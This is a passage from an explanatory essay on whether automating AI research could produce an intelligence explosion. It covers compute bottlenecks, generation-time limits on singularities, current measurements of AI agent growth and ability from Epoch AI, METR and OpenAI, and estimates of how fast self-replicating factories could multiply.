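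Whitfill and Wu got contradictory results when they estimated how easily researchers can replace computing power in AI research. When they counted all research computing, each could easily replace the other, but when they counted only experiments on the scale of the largest models, neither could replace the other at all.

As an intermediate case, suppose computing accounts for two thirds of research effort, since it accounts for about two thirds of research spending. If the number of AI researchers doubles and the computing for experiments stays the same, research effort rises by only 26%, and r must exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. But if software improvements also halve the computing each experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Researchers and experiments then both double, and the threshold for r returns to 1.

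The main question is therefore whether experiments need less computing as software improves. Eth and Davidson think they often would, and note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. AI researchers could also plan experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. This helps less if each generation has to test its ideas on the largest models the chips allow, because those experiments would never need less computing. Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed supply of chips would slow progress, which is partly why they halved their estimate of r.

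*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds training data as another possible limit. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from better data, which AI researchers could not necessarily produce by thinking. But they might be able to design new training tasks, particularly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

AI may also improve some parts of the process much more than others. Suppose that training a model has two steps, each of which uses half the computing, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needs any computing, the whole process is only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect limited gains like this, which they call "growth spurts", to be common. They also think AI's progress could accelerate in the narrow skills that improve algorithms while it advances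 more slowly at other work.

Another weakness of copies as a population is that they are all alike. People trained in different places make different mistakes and have different ideas, while a thousand copies of one model may follow the same line of thought. If so, λ would be lower for AI researchers than for the people whose work economists used to estimate r. With β at 0.5, a fall in λ from 0.6 to 0.4 turns acceleration into slowdown, as in the table near the start of this section.

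AI companies could partly avoid this by running fewer copies at higher speed. One researcher who does a month's thinking in a day can use each result in the next piece of work, and doesn't duplicate anyone else's. Companies could also train varied models, although each additional training run uses chips. No one has measured λ for large numbers of AI researchers, so estimates from human research may be too high or too low.

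### Improvement in rounds

All of these equations assume that progress is continuous, with each discovery immediately making every AI researcher more efficient. Real improvements come in rounds. Researchers design a better model and train it before it can help with the next one. The length of a round is called the generation time, and Ord shows that this length determines whether a finite-time singularity is possible.

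Suppose every round takes three months, so only 40 rounds can happen in ten years. If each round improves the software by a finite amount, the total improvement after ten years is still finite, however large each one is.

Doubling times were already shrinking towards zero in Roodman's example of reinvestment. In the fourth generation, each input grew from 42 to 1,806, which is more than five doublings. The same rule would reach infinity at a definite date in continuous time, but it never does in generations of equal length. Shrinking doubling times are therefore not enough for a singularity in this example, because the generations must also get shorter.

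Ord proves the exact condition. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds. A finite-time singularity occurs if and only if both of the following hold:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- The quantity keeps rising past every limit as the number of rounds increases.

Rounds lasting 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on shrink too slowly to meet the first condition, but rounds that halve in length each time meet it.

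The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985 that satisfies both conditions. Computers were doubling in speed about every two years. If AI systems took over the research, each doubling would also double the researchers' speed, so the next would take half as long. The doublings would take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, and the whole infinite series would fit within 4 years. The AD 1 population's doubling times halved in the same way. In the notation here, λ is 1 and β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find.

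Now suppose no round can take less than three months, perhaps because training and testing a new model takes that long. The next table shows computer speed in each case, starting from 1.

| Time from start | No minimum | Three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | | 512 |
| 10 years | | 537 million |

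The minimum removes the singularity but still leaves growth of 16-fold a year. From 3.5 years onwards, growth is exponential, as in Eden, but an AI generation could take weeks or months, while a human generation takes more than 20 years.

Eth and Davidson argue that training needn't set a lasting minimum on the length of each round of improvement. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, developers could use a threefold gain to shorten a two-month training run to about 20 days and the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. If they did this repeatedly, the length of a run could approach zero. Ord thinks this is very unlikely to continue indefinitely. Changes to the tools around a model may take seconds, but they affect only a small part of AI research, and such improvements would probably soon run out. New methods of initial training take months, and a new technology for making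 chips can take decades.

In the explosion Ord finds most plausible, growth would speed up as machines replaced people and the rounds got shorter, then settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds couldn't get any shorter. Eventually it would level off as the software approached some limit. Eth and Davidson also expect r to fall below 1 near such a limit, though they see no reason for the limit to be only slightly above human ability.

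Whether growth reaches infinity in finite time is a poor test of how disruptive it would be. Suppose rounds take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it becomes 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years from the start, it has 620 digits. Yet this process has no singularity. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, there is a singularity, but it takes about 100 years to arrive.

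Measurements over a short period can't show which kind of growth is under way. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be faster than exponential, but its capability would never become infinite if the rate kept rising by equal steps. An r above 1 is evidence for an explosion, though r could fall later or the rounds could stop getting shorter. AI research could also transform the pace of progress without accelerating. If it ran at a steady ten times the speed of human research, every year would bring a decade of progress.

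## Measurements of how fast AI and machines are multiplying now

A software intelligence explosion would take place on a fixed stock of chips, but today both the stock of chips and the budgets of the companies that use them are growing quickly. Current data therefore mix several kinds of growth. The number of AI workers, the ability of each one and the pace of research have different doubling times, and one can rise without the others.

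### How many AI workers the chips can run

The amount of AI computing power that companies buy each quarter is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This is more like a doubling time for births than for population, because it measures additions rather than the total. Quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, they grew about 6-fold, which is a doubling every 4.6 months. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

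The installed stock has grown faster than sales. Epoch AI estimated that the stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every 7 months, and later found that it tripled in 2025, doubling every 7.6 months. This can happen for a while if sales used to grow faster, as they did here. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the doubling time of the stock will lengthen towards nine months.

The number of copies of a model that can run at once is the total computing power divided by the amount each copy needs. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that better algorithms have more than tripled the number of models a given set of chips can run in each of the past five years. If the stock of chips also triples each year, the number of possible copies rises ninefold a year and doubles every 3.8 months. The rate of software progress is much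 less certain than the growth in chips. The estimates in the previous section range from 1.09-fold to 10-fold a year, so if chips still triple, copies would double every 7 months at the low end and every 2.4 months at the high end.

80,000 Hours also considers a scenario in which software progress speeds up. If 10 million AI workers fit three years of progress into one, the same chips could then run 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as many, or 270 million. If the number of chips doubled the year after, there would be 540 million, even with no further improvement in software.

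Raw computing speed may understate the growth in hardware. An AI agent, a model that works through a task over many steps, also needs memory and fast links between chips. The Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists among its November 2026 reports, takes these into account. By this measure, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, doubling about every five and a half months, while computing speed grew 2.6-fold.

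These are all figures for how many copies the chips could run at a fixed level of ability. Companies also use new chips to train larger models, let models think for longer and serve customers. A more direct count comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. Before June 2026, agents in the company's research organisation worked fewer total hours than its people did. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. (An hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's.)

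Spending on these agents has grown faster still, with Epoch AI estimating that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. At that rate, it would rise 4,096-fold in a year, while the company's spending on computing is growing about threefold a year. Monthly doubling is therefore a sign that agents are spreading through the company from a low starting point, much as a new town grows when people move in. It is weak evidence of how quickly AI workers can multiply once everyone is using them.

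### What each worker can do

The best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. The evaluation organisation METR tracks it. Tadepalli gives its doubling time as 196 days for 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023, equivalent to 3.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth a year. The 95% ranges, 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days, do not quite overlap, so the speed-up is probably real.

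A horizon that keeps doubling every 131 days is growing exponentially, which is compatible with research at a steady pace. Accelerating research should shorten the doubling time, but larger training runs could too. If software accounts for 46% of the growth, as Tadepalli assumes, software alone would double the horizon about every 285 days.

A longer horizon may not change how much research gets done, either. Suppose a model's horizon doubles from four-hour programming tasks to eight-hour ones, but the researchers who use it spend most of their time choosing experiments and waiting for results. Their work would barely speed up. They would also have to check what the model did, since it fails half the time on eight-hour tasks.

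METR (2026) also notes that scoring each task as a pass or a fail discards information about partial success, and that the method doesn't fully specify how much money, computing or calendar time a person or an agent may use. METR proposes a second measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement. Agents usually do better than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones.

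METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, it estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then had agents start from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds, and spent more than $10,000. The improvements that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to find were noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but no model had an expenditure horizon above about $3,000, an amount for which a person would be expected to achieve a 1.2% improvement.

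Stronger models have come out since, and METR thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, so the result probably understates what agents can do now. It's more useful as evidence about running many copies of an agent. Even if an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, running it twice doesn't double the gain. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and the first run uses up many of them. If that's right, a larger population of identical agents would add much less than its size suggests.

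The contest also provides a little evidence on whether ideas are getting harder to find. The human effort behind each successful entry seems to have stayed about the same since January 2025, although METR expected it to rise. That would mean β is near zero for this problem, but the evidence comes only from the two interviews and an AI model's rough estimates of how long each entry took.

### The pace of research

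In November, OpenAI published a second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which covers how often agents succeed at the research tasks people give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% completed unaided | 46% completed unaided |
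| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% completed unaided | 35% completed unaided |

Success also varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

The success rate for the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, but research on those tasks did not become twice as fast, because the share left for people fell only from 77% to 54%. If checking took no time and failed attempts saved no time, the same researchers could complete 43% more of these tasks. In practice, checking does take time, and failed attempts may well save some. Changes in which tasks researchers give to agents could also distort the measured improvement. As researchers come to trust agents more, they may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement, or learn which requests to avoid, which would exaggerate it.

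OpenAI had warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with such figures. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what agents produced, and the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck as the others get faster. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its available computing power had also grown greatly.

Other measures of AI's help also show activity increasing more than progress. METR cites Anthropic's report that its Mythos model raised the amount of code its staff merged 8-fold, but the staff estimated their productivity gain at closer to 4-fold. METR's survey of other users found a productivity gain of about 2-fold. METR urges caution with both productivity figures.

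OpenAI's percentages also describe individual tasks, not finished models. Over a year, agents can become able to complete many more tasks even while models improve no faster than usual, particularly if the tasks they still can't do are the ones that hold up research.

AI could also be a major cause of progress without making it faster than before. Suppose each new model takes 30% more research than the last, and AI tools make researchers 30% more productive over the same period. Models would then improve at the same pace as before, but without the tools, progress would have slowed by almost a quarter. Chip companies kept Moore's law steady in a similar way, by hiring many more researchers.

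As computing budgets grow, a company could easily credit its AI agents for faster progress that came from more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4-fold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. If computing makes up two thirds of research effort, as in one case in the previous section, a 4-fold increase in computing raises effort 2.5-fold with the same staff and no help from AI.

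The agents also cost money. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day by the November report. At list prices, $2,400 a day is $600,000 over 250 working days, enough to hire another researcher. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. Part of the gain from agents therefore resembles the gain from hiring more staff, and would end if spending stopped rising.

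### Factories that copy themselves

Robots multiply much more slowly than AI software. Their number most recently took six years to double, and people still do much of the work of building them. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, estimates how fast robots could multiply if AI directed them and they did all the physical work. Factories would together make the parts, the machines and eventually more factories, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

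Davidson and Hadshar's first estimate starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note gives these figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) If all that output were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They think that factories running day and night under skilled AI direction could cut this to a year or less.

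The second estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000 a year, so one that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost of building new factories quickly raises this to one or two years, and removing the cost of human planning lowers it to about one year.

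The agreement between the two estimates is only modest evidence, because both depend on rough guesses about how much AI would raise productivity. Manufacturing also relies on mines, power stations and roads, which would have to double too. Davidson and Hadshar give the initial doubling time as about a year in one place and "a few years" in another.

Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be faster because production generally gets cheaper with experience. If robots follow the pattern of the whole economy, every three doublings in their number will halve their cost and double their growth rate. Davidson and Hadshar also estimate a carrying capacity of 100 trillion robots, assuming that robots use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and that each needs 100 watts, as a human body does. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots exist, so about 30 doublings would be possible.

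By the end, the doubling time would be a few hours. With a more favourable learning rate, it would be less than a second, which is absurd for a physical factory, so we can learn little from this extrapolation about the shortest possible doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar therefore use animals to estimate a limit. Fruit flies, which have brains and can respond to their surroundings, can double their numbers in days in ideal conditions. Rats, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

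Fruit flies prove that something with a brain can copy itself in days, but not that an industrial economy can. Larger and more complex organisms generally take longer to reproduce. Some bacteria double within hours, while a human generation takes more than 20 years. Machines that copy themselves would also have to smelt steel and make computer chips, which flies don't. Tiny machines might multiply quickly and then join into larger ones, but insect metamorphosis is a poor precedent because it rearranges one body rather than combining millions. The machines would also need to take instructions and change jobs as the economy required, whereas a fly inherits most of its behaviour.

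How much this matters depends on the minimum doubling time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that the growth rate doubles after every three doublings until the doubling time reaches that minimum.

| Shortest possible doubling time | Time for 30 doublings |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 4.8 years |
| 6 weeks, as for rats | 6.7 years |
| 6 months | 16 years |
| 1 year | 30 years |

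Whether machines end up multiplying more like flies or like rats makes a difference of less than two years. It matters far more whether their doubling time can fall much below a year at all, which probably depends on the slowest part of the production loop, perhaps a chip plant or a power station.

### Separating acceleration from spending

More chips, longer time horizons and more automated tasks can all come from larger budgets. To detect self-sustaining acceleration, researchers would have to measure how quickly the computing needed for a fixed level of performance falls, and compare this with the growth of research inputs, including staff, agents and experiments. If efficiency doubled at shorter and shorter intervals while those purchased inputs stayed the same, AI's own improvement would have to be the cause. Acceleration that occurred only when budgets rose would be the result of spending.

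Tadepalli's simulations support this choice of measurement. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs in the model. Knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%, and knowing the growth rate of the time horizon would remove almost none. The horizon already grows fast enough in most of the simulations that a more exact figure rarely changes the outcome.

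METR's expenditure horizon could help with the agents' side of the comparison because it includes the cost of experiments. If agents matched people at every budget, their curves would no longer cross and the horizon would lose its meaning. Researchers could then measure how much each extra dollar of agent work improves efficiency, as economists already do for human research.

Companies have the data to run a better test than outsiders can, but their results are hard to compare because they publish different statistics. A company could give a team a fixed number of chips and staff and time each of several successive doublings of efficiency. The team would have to use only AI models it had improved itself, since otherwise it would benefit from progress made elsewhere in the company.
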